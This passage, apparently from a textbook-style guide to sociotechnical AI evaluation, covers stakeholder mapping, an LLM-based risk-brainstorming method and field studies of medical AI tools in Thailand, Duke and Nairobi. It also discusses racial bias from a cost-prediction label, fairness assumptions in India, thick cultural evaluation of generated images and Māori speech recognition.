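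For this reason, the six-step search covers the workflow, the data, hidden work, non-use and outside harm before anyone is asked for names. Ready-made categories also have blind spots, but the interviews can correct some of them because people may name someone who fits none of the categories.

### Ranking by power, legitimacy and urgency

A thorough search can produce more groups than anyone has time to interview. Managers often decide among them with a scheme that Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood published in 1997. It uses three attributes:

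- power, the ability to make the organisation do something it otherwise would not;
- legitimacy, the general perception that a claim is proper;
- urgency, which a claim has if it is important to the person making it and cannot wait.

Mitchell, Agle and Wood predicted that managers give low priority to a stakeholder with one attribute, moderate priority to one with two, and high priority to one with all three. For the consultation software, the result might look like this:

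| Stakeholder | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of the practice, who must soon renew the contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| The software supplier | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| A stroke survivor with a wrong dose on file | No | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| A relative whom a file wrongly describes as violent | No | Yes | No | Low |

The stroke survivor ties with the supplier. If the practice breaks the tie by power, or ranks by power alone, as many project teams do in effect, the supplier gets the meeting. The relative comes last even though the error could have serious consequences, for example in a child custody dispute. Urgency doesn't raise the relative's rank, because someone who has never heard of the error cannot press for a correction.

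Mitchell, Agle and Wood meant to describe whom managers pay attention to, based on how managers perceive each claim. They used the term "dependent" stakeholders for people with urgent and legitimate claims but no power, such as the residents affected by the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. These people depend on someone more powerful to take up their case. It is a mistake to use a prediction about managers' attention as a rule for whom to consult.

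The scheme helps identify who can block a tool or force a change to it. For deciding whom to interview first, it makes more sense to rank groups by how badly the tool could hurt them and whether anyone could undo the damage. Groups whose concerns nobody else is likely to raise should also move up. By these criteria, the stroke survivor and the relative come before the supplier.

### Extending the list with a language model

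*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a program that automates snowball sampling. It uses a large language model to suggest stakeholders, then has the model play each of them and propose risks. The results are meant as a starting point for a workshop with real people.

The program begins with a short list of roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. For each role, it describes the planned use of AI to the model and asks which other stakeholders the system would significantly affect, or who would have influence over it. It adds the answers to the list and repeats the question for the new roles. If S is the current list, then

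next list = S ∪ {all roles suggested by members of S}

To avoid near-duplicates, the program converts each role description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It merges two roles if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, reaches a set threshold. Merging could remove a distinct group from the list, since "patients" and "patients with impaired speech" are similar phrases. The search stops when a round produces no new roles or after a maximum number of rounds. This stopping rule counts roles, while the one for human interviews counts concerns.

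The program then builds a network by drawing an arrow from each role to the roles it suggested. It discards statistically weak links and adds the rest from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would create a loop, so that information flows in one direction. The version that worked best was a "small-world" network, in which related roles form tight clusters and a few links connect distant clusters. In each round, every simulated role receives the risks its immediate predecessors proposed in the previous round and proposes its own.

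Finally, the program ranks the risks by the position in the network of the roles that raised them. One measure of position, degree centrality, is high for roles with many links. Another, betweenness centrality, is high for roles that often lie on the shortest path between two others, and so connect groups that have little other contact. The score of a risk is the sum over its contributors:

score(risk) = Σ centrality(role), over all roles that raised the risk

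For example, if a parent with a betweenness of 0.3 and a policymaker with 0.2 both raise a risk, the risk scores 0.5. Ranking by degree favours widely recognised problems, while ranking by betweenness is meant to favour problems that only someone between two groups would notice.

The first evaluation concerned companion chatbots, which offer conversation and emotional support. In eight workshops, 45 developers and other AI professionals, including researchers and students, had listed 244 risks without prompts. Zhou and colleagues matched these with the output of their program and of two simpler methods. Five specialists in AI ethics rated the risks, and the team converted all ratings to a five-point scale. "Overall quality" below combines plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability and how specific the risk is to chatbots. All the network versions shown rank risks by betweenness.

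| Method | Overall quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt to one model | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Simulated roles without a network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Small-world network, 30 fixed roles | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Random network, five roles plus snowballing | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, five roles plus snowballing | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Small-world network, 30 roles plus snowballing | 3.94 | 3.42 |

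The list of stakeholders made more difference than the shape of the network, although Zhou and colleagues emphasise the latter. With five fixed roles, the small-world network did about as well as a single prompt. Extending the list raised novelty by 1.12 points, whereas replacing a random network with a small-world one raised it by only 0.26. Ranking by degree gave slightly higher overall quality (4.05) but lower novelty (3.18).

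The evaluation doesn't show that the program finds risks that people miss. Only 108 of the 244 risks that workshop participants listed, or 44%, matched anything the systems produced, and the comparison covered only these matched risks. It therefore excluded any risk that no participant had thought of, although the method is meant to find such risks. The risk rated most novel, which the simulated parent raised, was that unhealthy reliance on a chatbot could hinder social development. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had documented this harm, and the workshop participants had also listed social alienation through over-reliance.

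The second evaluation tested whether the program's output helps people think. Forty young chatbot users, most from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Five teams received a report listing risks from the professionals' workshops, and six received one listing the same number of risks from the program. Each team then drew a "futures wheel", starting from the chatbot and repeatedly asking what would happen next, through three layers of consequences.

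| Average risks per team | Professionals' list | Program's list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second layer | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third layer | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the program's list found more social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4 per team) and more system failures (3.5 against none), but slightly fewer risks to privacy and security (1.0 against 1.5). This is more encouraging than the first evaluation, because real people did the final thinking. But with so few teams, one or two talkative ones could account for much of the difference, and a count of risks does not show how many are real or serious. Both groups also started from a list, so the study cannot show how either would compare with teams that started without one. It also included no clinicians or social workers.

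Zhou and colleagues warn against using the program to avoid involving real people. Simulated stakeholders may be caricatures, particularly of marginalised groups, and organisations must not present their output to auditors or regulators as testimony. Olteanu and colleagues think some other objections to simulated opinions would remain however much the models improved. Using the program to extend a list of stakeholders is easier to defend, because the analyst can check whether a suggested group exists and then talk to its members. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that if a role such as mental health advocate turns out to be central to the simulation, the organisers have a reason to spend money on recruiting people with that experience.

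## Watching how the work is done

A list of stakeholders does not show what they do all day. Managers describe work as the steps in a manual, a job description or a flow chart. The people doing it also take short cuts, wait for colleagues, correct each other's mistakes and decide what to skip when the queue grows. Safety researchers call the two versions "work as imagined" and "work as done". On the conventional coal face in Durham, for example, the official version left out the daily bargaining over "made work".

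Interviews correct only part of the managers' picture, because people rarely mention what has become routine, know mainly their own part of the work, and may keep quiet about a workaround that breaks a rule. They also can't say how a new tool will behave in conditions nobody has tried. Observation has gaps too. An observer can see a nurse retake a photograph, but the nurse has to explain why, so it makes sense to watch first and then ask about what happened.

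### A procedure

1. Before the tool arrives, shadow the people who will use it or act on its output. Follow them through whole shifts, including busy ones.
2. Record each handover: who passes what to whom, by what means, and how long the other person waits.
3. Record each workaround, and ask afterwards what problem it solves.
4. Record time pressure, such as queues, interruptions and the minutes available per case.
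5. Mark the point where the tool's output would arrive, who would see it, who must act on it, and what that person will already have done by then.
6. Return once the tool is running.

Workplaces that look alike on paper can do the same work very differently. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation of software for British general practices. Patients request an appointment through an online questionnaire, and the software suggests which team should respond, by what means and how urgently. One request could involve five people: the patient, the person who accepted or changed the suggestion, the person who contacted the patient, the person who entered the appointment in the diary, and the clinician who dealt with it. The practices most involved in the software's early development had many online requests and a rotating team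 of medics to sort them. The software was less suited to practices where staff who were not doctors did the sorting or where few requests came in online. At some practices, the evaluators struggled to find any relevant activity to observe.

To prepare for the software, practices also replaced eight urgency labels, such as "24-hour" and "2-week", with three: urgent, soon and routine. Each old label had a new equivalent, so the proportions should have stayed about the same, but they shifted significantly without any influence from the algorithm. Someone who compared only the periods before and after the whole project might have attributed this shift to the algorithm, so observers need to start before the preparations do.

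### Eye screening in Thailand

A well-known field study of a medical AI tool examined a Google model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. The model identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

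Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). They visited regularly over eight months while a parallel study measured the model's performance (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020).

Most nurses felt they could recognise a diseased eye but not judge how severe the disease was. They emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and sent some abnormal ones by instant message, hoping for a quick reply. They expected the model to help them learn. Some doctors dismissed the nurses' readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), and the nurses hoped the model's results would support them.

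The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in rooms that were not dark enough, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their images. Under the original rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This could mean lost wages, a difficult journey and needless worry. Rejections frustrated nurses when they believed the eye was healthy, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing the picture. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had poor internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but only ten could be screened in the first two hours.

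A model can be very accurate on the images it accepts and still leave many patients without an answer. If a clinic screens 100 people, and the model rejects the images of 20 and grades the other 80 with 95% accuracy, only 76 people get a correct result.

During the study, the researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image together with the patient's records before anyone made a referral. Because of the observations, an assessment of the tool also had to cover the share of images rejected, the time patients waited and the cost of an unnecessary referral, in addition to accuracy. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the later report on the tool's performance in the Thai programme, gives an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% received a referral, but this figure includes referrals for eye disease,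 poor eyesight and unusable images.

Some of the practical problems have outlasted the model. A comment in The Lancet Digital Health, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), reported that slow connections and difficulties with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) cites the Thai connection failures as a reason to do the first sorting in the clinic and upload only the images that may need a referral. But its test used a public image collection that does not represent rural or poorly connected clinics.

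### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Sepsis Watch, the early-warning tool at Duke University Hospital, came to depend on nurses in ways its designers had not planned. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins describe how the nurses made it usable. PS News (2023) describes their research as a two-year study. Earlier in the project, Elish had spent about 15 hours observing two hospital departments and about 20 hours interviewing clinicians, technologists and administrators.

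Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team passed the warnings to doctors, who sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion. The news article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes one of the nurses, Dina Sarro, on doctors asking why the system had flagged a patient: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how the nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules to develop new routines that made the warnings more acceptable. The work around the tool also included writing communication protocols and training materials and dealing with workplace politics. Elish and Watkins call all of this "repair work".

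These observations show that using the tool takes the nurses' time, tact and standing with doctors. Its success at Duke is therefore weaker evidence that it would work at other hospitals. A hospital that installed the same model without such nurses would fall into the portability trap.

The study can't show how much the repair work contributed, because it had no comparison group in which nurses passed on the warnings without doing that work. Elish also co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with staff of the Duke institute that helped develop the tool. Her closeness to the project probably helped her gain access, but it makes her a less independent judge of whether the tool succeeded.

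### AI Consult in Nairobi

More recent evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adapted the tool to the clinicians' work.

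The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button. An audit of 100 cases found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Penda rebuilt it to run in the background of every visit. A green tick now means no concern, a yellow bell means optional advice, and a red pop-up means a serious problem. Clinicians must acknowledge the pop-up but can still overrule it.

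Penda struggled to find the right moment to give clinicians advice. It first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and felt uncomfortable retracting them. The check now runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis. An early version showed nothing when all was well, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda fixed this by showing a green tick when the check found no problems.

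From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half so that Penda could count the alerts they would have received. In the first month, Penda provided training but no further encouragement. It also shadowed clinicians at every clinic that month and found that responses came too slowly to be useful when many clinicians used the system at once, a fault that testing had missed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up visits after the patient had gone to collect medicine, and Penda had to coach them to write during the consultation.

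At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. From March, experienced users coached their colleagues, staff discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and each clinician learned how their figure compared with others'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

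A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Korom and colleagues report the relative reduction in errors and the "number needed to treat", here the number of visits with the tool for each error avoided. The error rates follow from these:

error rate without the tool = 1 / (number needed to treat × relative reduction)

For diagnosis, this gives 1 / (18.1 × 0.16), or about 35%.

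| Type of error | Rate without the tool, from March | Rate with the tool, from March | Relative reduction from March | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. Korom and colleagues regard the later improvement as evidence that active support matters. This is plausible, but by then the software was also faster and the clinicians had more practice, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the three. The ratings were rough, since two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

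Fewer errors in clinical notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool did improve the records, and reviewers more often judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had it.

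The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought their response justified in only 28%. The problem looks more like too little reliance than too much, although counting the alerts that clinicians followed is not enough to measure either. A better model alone would probably not solve it, because most of the alerts from GPT-4o, now an old model, were already sound.

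The trial may also have missed some benefits. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted the clinician to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. A count of treatment failures within two weeks could easily miss a case like this.

The assessment of AI Consult changed twice. Shadowing suggested that its weak first month was partly due to slow responses and late note-taking, which Penda could correct. The trial then found no detectable improvement in patients' health within two weeks, despite better records.

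### Eleven recurring problems

Some of these problems recur across tools and countries. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) sorts them into eleven types. The researchers first studied an English social welfare organisation that was introducing a tool to help prevent falls among older people. Over six months, the lead researcher observed for more than 100 hours and conducted 53 interviews. The team then reviewed 22 long-term studies of other tools and held five workshops with 15 practitioners.

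| Stage | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Inconsistent data | A hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test while introducing a tool that used the results |
| | Poor physical conditions | Thai nurses took photographs in rooms that were not dark |
| | Restricted data | An Indian health programme wanted to find people excluded because of caste, but recording caste could expose them to harm |
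| Interpreting the output | Hidden predictors | Practitioners rely on visual cues that the model does not have |
| | Mismatched objectives | Child welfare caseworkers consider immediate danger, while the tool predicts long-term risk |
| | Missed decision point | Overworked nurses could not print and deliver computer-generated medical histories, so doctors rarely saw them |
| Taking action | Too little causal information | Staff looked to the factors behind a risk score for help in choosing services, but could not change those factors |
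| | Conflicts of values | An evaluation of a tool for eye doctors led to a dispute over their right to disagree with it |
| Any stage | Disrupted workflows | Sepsis Watch removed the need for some face-to-face discussion |
| | Limited understanding | Radiologists had too little information to make sense of predictions they disagreed with |
| | Additional labour | Care workers had to collect and enter data for the tool |

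Reinmund and colleagues describe three ways such problems arise. Managers far from the work may set the tool's aims too early, for example by choosing to predict long-term costs when staff have to make urgent decisions. Technical limits may prevent the tool from representing something important. Users may also not use the tool as its designers intended, for example when they trust what they can see over a score that doesn't take it into account. Developers' ignorance therefore doesn't explain all of these problems.

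An observer can use the table as a checklist, but it does not show how common or serious each problem is. The table draws on the Thai and Duke studies, among other sources, so its fit with them does not independently confirm it. Penda provides a somewhat better check. Advice that arrived after the patient had left for the pharmacy is a clear case of a missed decision point.

### Cards and worksheets

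Many organisations will not pay for months of fieldwork. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka's *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling* (STCM) turns the eleven problems into a workshop method. Each problem has a card with a definition and icon on the front and an example and questions on the back. Participants discuss whether the problem could affect their own tool and place the card on a chart of likelihood and severity. They then fill in a worksheet for the most serious problems. They sketch eight remedies in eight minutes, compare them with a list of ready-made ones, and combine the best into a plan.

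The researchers tried the method with 26 people at two English organisations working on AI tools. At an adult social services department, ten participants discussed all eleven cards in 105 minutes and then planned remedies. At a primary care network, 16 participants got through only three cards in 47 minutes and had no time for remedies. One of them later said the first activity by itself "just kind of got everyone riled up".

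In interviews with 11 participants, most said they liked the physical cards, and ten had used the examples in their discussions. A member of the team introducing the primary care tool was surprised by how critical its users were. The director of the social services department realised that a wider rollout would require much more data sharing than expected, and two colleagues took the planned remedies into later meetings. But the rating scale confused people, because some took "severity" to mean danger to the project and others danger to the organisation's reputation. The earlier version they used offered only ready-made remedies, which most participants at the social services department found restrictive. The researchers designed the eight-minute exercise in response, but have not yet tested it in a workshop.

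The study measured whether participants found the method valuable. It had no control group or long-term follow-up, so it cannot show whether the workshops predicted real problems or prevented any. In the pilot, participants also drew a map of how the tool was used in practice, but the researchers dropped this activity to save time. Without the map, the workshop depends even more on what participants remember and are willing to say in front of their managers. At the social services department, a data analyst learned from a prevention manager that social workers were swamped with reports, and no social worker was there to describe it. The cards are a good way to discuss what an observer has found, but they are a poor substitute for watching the work itself.

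### Slow, local and hard to generalise

Field studies can be useful even when developers release new models every few weeks or months. People often object that these studies take too long and reveal little about other places, and eight months is a long time at that pace. But the Thai researchers did their fieldwork alongside a study of the model's performance, and Penda needed only a month to find and correct a serious fault. The findings can also still apply after the model is replaced, since a faster or more accurate one wouldn't help a clinician who writes up the visit after the patient has left.

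Analysts can learn from field studies what problems to look for, but they still have to measure how often those problems occur locally. The medical news site MDedge reported a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. This supports the lesson from Thailand that image quality depends on who takes the picture and where. But because the rate differed threefold between two kinds of clinic, analysts shouldn't assume the Thai rejection rate applies in another setting.

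The objection is partly right, because people may work differently when someone is watching, and a few weeks of shadowing will probably miss rare but serious errors. Penda's clinics are private, urban and unusually well organised, with regular audits and feedback, so AI Consult might do more good in a weaker system, or fail there for lack of support. Wilson and colleagues suggest treating each new site as a new version of the tool, with its own round of consultation and testing. This advice is sound but expensive to follow, so a deployer with hundreds of sites will have to choose a varied sample.

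Findings also go out of date. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, 2026) describes a chatbot that gave staff at a large Southeast Asian hospital quick access to rosters, drug information and guidelines. In a pilot that began in the emergency department in 2020, the chatbot cut the time to look up a roster from 2–3 minutes to 5–10 seconds. The hospital launched it more widely in December 2023. Departments then had to keep its data up to date, which meant extra work for no obvious benefit, and an outside agency began to vet every upload. Around July 2024, the hospital moved its rosters to a new app that could not connect to the chatbot, so the chatbot lost its most popular content. The hospital shut it down in February 2025.

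Yeow reconstructed this from 16 interviews and the minutes of 19 meetings, so researchers can also discover such problems without direct observation. But no study of the emergency department in 2020 could have found a conflict with an app that the hospital adopted four years later. Someone needs to look again whenever there is a change in the software, rules or staffing around a tool.

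## Reconstructing the history and culture of the setting

A patient may refuse to be photographed because of something that happened before they were born. Past decisions also shape records. A column headed "cost" reflects what somebody chose to pay for, and one headed "family" reflects whom somebody chose to count. Analysts need three histories, each with its own sources.

| History | What to find out | Where to look |
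|---|---|---|
| How the institution has treated these people | Whom it refused, punished, watched or ignored, and what they now expect of it | Court judgments, official inquiries, ombudsman's reports, community newspapers, former clients |
| How the data got their categories and labels | Who chose them and why, who fills them in, and who is missing | Old forms, coding manuals, billing rules, the clerks who enter the data |
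| What earlier tools left behind | Which databases, habits and grievances have outlived them | Procurement records, past evaluations, complaints, staff who used the old system |

People's past experience with an institution helps to predict how they will respond to a new tool. Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly accused of benefit fraud, for example, have reason to fear the next screening system. The institution's past use of similar tools helps to predict what it will do with the new one. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) that the stated purpose of one facial-recognition system in India changed from detecting criminals to finding missing children and then to arresting protesters. This is a reason to treat the stated purpose of a similar system as provisional.

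A history is most useful when it leads to a prediction that someone can check. For example, knowing that a health system has served Black patients badly is a reason for concern, and it also leads to the prediction that the system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. One research team was able to test that prediction against the data.

### A health score that predicted cost

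American health systems run "care management" programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use a commercial score to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used score at a large academic hospital, using data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

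The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next. Race was not among its inputs. To check for bias, the researchers asked whether the same score meant the same thing for both groups:

average Y of Black patients with score R = average Y of White patients with score R

The score roughly passes if Y is cost, since at the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995. But it fails if Y is the number of active chronic conditions, because Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8.

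Both results can be true because spending depends on how much care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. Suppose, for simplicity, that a health system spends $2,000 per condition on a White patient and $1,500 per condition on a Black patient. A predicted cost of $6,000 then means three conditions for the White patient and four for the Black patient. Ranking patients by predicted cost would treat these two as equally needy, even if the predictions were perfect.

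The history of the label explains the difference in spending. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on other barriers to care, such as transport, jobs and child care, and on doctors' misperceptions of Black patients' pain. Black patients also trust the health system less. Some studies trace this partly to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In a recent trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Black patients at the hospital had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which fits this account, but how much each cause contributed cannot be determined from the hospital's data.

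*Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) uses the case to argue that explaining a model's output can require an account of the society that produced its data. A list of the inputs behind a low score might include low past spending, but not why that spending was low.

How many more Black patients would a better target select? The study gives two answers, which people often confuse.

| How patients reach the top 3% | Share who are Black |
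|---|---|
| Commercial score | 17.7% |
| Commercial score, after simulated swaps | 46.5% |
| New model trained on total cost | 14.1% |
| New model trained on avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| New model trained on active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

To get the 46.5% figure, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This measures the size of the disparity, using health information that nobody has when making the prediction. The last three rows give results for new models, tested on patients who weren't used in training. Changing only the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

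The manufacturer had reasons to make the algorithm predict cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The patients selected by the new cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, and those selected by the illness model for 12.1%. But illness is the better target, because care management works mainly by preventing medical crises and increases some other costs, such as primary care.

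Doctors' involvement made little difference to the share of Black patients among those enrolled, which was 19.2%. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted conditions would have given 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a label shaped by past access to care, because doctors can record only what they have diagnosed. Someone who avoids clinics looks healthier than they are. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but those measurements too exist only for people who come in. The new target probably still understates the needs of patients with the least access to care.

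The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reanalyzed the case by comparing two models that differed only in their label, and again found that training on health substantially reduced the gap.

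### Fairness tests that do not fit India

The American researchers could test for bias because the hospital recorded race and they knew to look for it. Both conditions can fail elsewhere. Sambasivan and colleagues reviewed policy documents, news reports and earlier research, and interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts, each with 10 to 30 years' experience with marginalised Indian communities or in social justice. They found that common methods for testing fairness rest on assumptions about society that often do not hold in India.

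| Assumption | What they found in India |
|---|---|
| Each record describes one person | Women borrow phones, people change numbers often, and male heads of household answer surveys for women |
| The data cover the population | About half of Indians had no internet access, mostly women, rural people and Adivasis (indigenous peoples) |
| Race and gender are the main divisions to test | Caste, religion, class, disability, ethnicity and sexual orientation also matter |
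| A proxy means the same thing everywhere | Many postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses, and a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village |
| People can challenge a bad decision | Automation had removed local officials who used to help, and journalists rarely investigated algorithms |

Caste is an inherited, ranked status that can affect a person's job, marriage and safety. Dalits, whom the system places at the bottom, make up about 17% of India's population. A surname, occupation, neighbourhood or language can act as a proxy for caste in a model that has no field for it. A lender could therefore pass every test for race and gender bias while refusing Dalits who would have repaid. Testing for caste bias is difficult because India has no equivalent of the large public collections of names that American researchers can use to estimate people's backgrounds,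 and recording caste directly creates its own risks.

Categories can also misrepresent how people live. Members of the Hijra community, a marginalised transgender and intersex group, may share one home, and a model built around family units may flag this as fraud. Some women expected credit scoring to be biased against women, so they took out loans in male relatives' names and repaid the loans themselves. A model trained on those records would classify the men as reliable borrowers.

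The definition of fairness may differ between settings. India's constitution allows "reservations", quotas meant to repair centuries of exclusion. Suppose that 200 qualified applicants compete for 100 university places, and 30 of them belong to a group with a 30% quota. A common fairness test called equal opportunity requires that qualified applicants from each group have the same chance of admission, so this group would get 15 places. The quota admits all 30, which leaves 70 places for the other 170 applicants, a 41% chance each. This result would fail the test badly, although the university had followed the policy. An analyst has to find out which definition of fairness applies to the decision before choosing a formula.

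Local data alone may not solve the problem. The supplier of a facial-recognition system used by police in eight Indian states adapted a Western model by retraining it on photographs of film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned and able-bodied. Sambasivan and colleagues argue more generally that adjusting a model's output can be cosmetic if the people it affects have no say in the system and no way to complain.

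The interviews are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. The researchers interviewed 36 experts in English, 25 of them men. All five researchers worked at Google and describe themselves as privileged by class or caste. The experts' worries may also differ from public opinion. In a 2019 international survey, Indians were the most likely to call AI exciting and mostly good for society.

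### "Thick" evaluation of culture

Error rates miss some cultural failures. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished a thin description of a wink, the closing of one eye, from a thick description, which includes what the wink means to the people present. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI-generated images. Most tests of such images are thin. They compare an image with reference pictures or count skin tones.

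The researchers, also at Google, worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Participants wrote prompts about their own cultures, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They commented on the resulting images individually, then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers left "good representation" undefined so that participants could define it themselves. The participants' comments fell into five categories.

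| Category | What participants checked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look right? | The model could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Are expected things absent? | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
| Specificity | Does it show this group or a neighbouring one? | A sari looked Marathi, while other regions have their own styles |
| Coherence | Do the elements belong together? | People were boating at a Sikh temple, where nobody does |
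| Connotation | What does the image imply? | Every Pakistani man had a beard, which fits a Western stereotype |

A thin test can handle the first category, because there is only one Lotus Tower to compare an image against. The other categories increasingly require someone who knows the place. Participants could often tell that an image was wrong before they could explain why, and some could only say that it had a "vibe". A scoring guide written by outsiders would miss these reactions.

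The discussions also changed what participants wanted. In Pakistan, one group debated whether images should counter stereotypes by showing clean, modern cities or include electricity poles. A woman from Kashmir said that adding women in headscarves, which might count as diversity in the West, only reproduced the majority where she lived. She wanted to see Muslim women without headscarves and women of other faiths as well.

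Thick evaluation is slow and does not produce a score for comparing models. Qadri and colleagues do not claim that their five categories apply beyond the three countries, and they leave open how developers should use the results. The method therefore works best alongside thin tests. Workshops can establish what matters, and a developer can then count what can be counted, such as how often men in a set of images have beards.

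### How Te Hiku Media built Māori speech recognition

In New Zealand, Māori built the technology themselves, for a language the state had suppressed. From the late nineteenth century, schools taught Māori children in English and often punished them for speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. Many parents stopped passing it on, and by the 1980s few children were growing up with it. Te reo Māori became an official language in 1987.

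Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north, dates from 1991. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers by 2017, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. It needed software that could recognise spoken Māori, which had to be trained on recordings with matching text.

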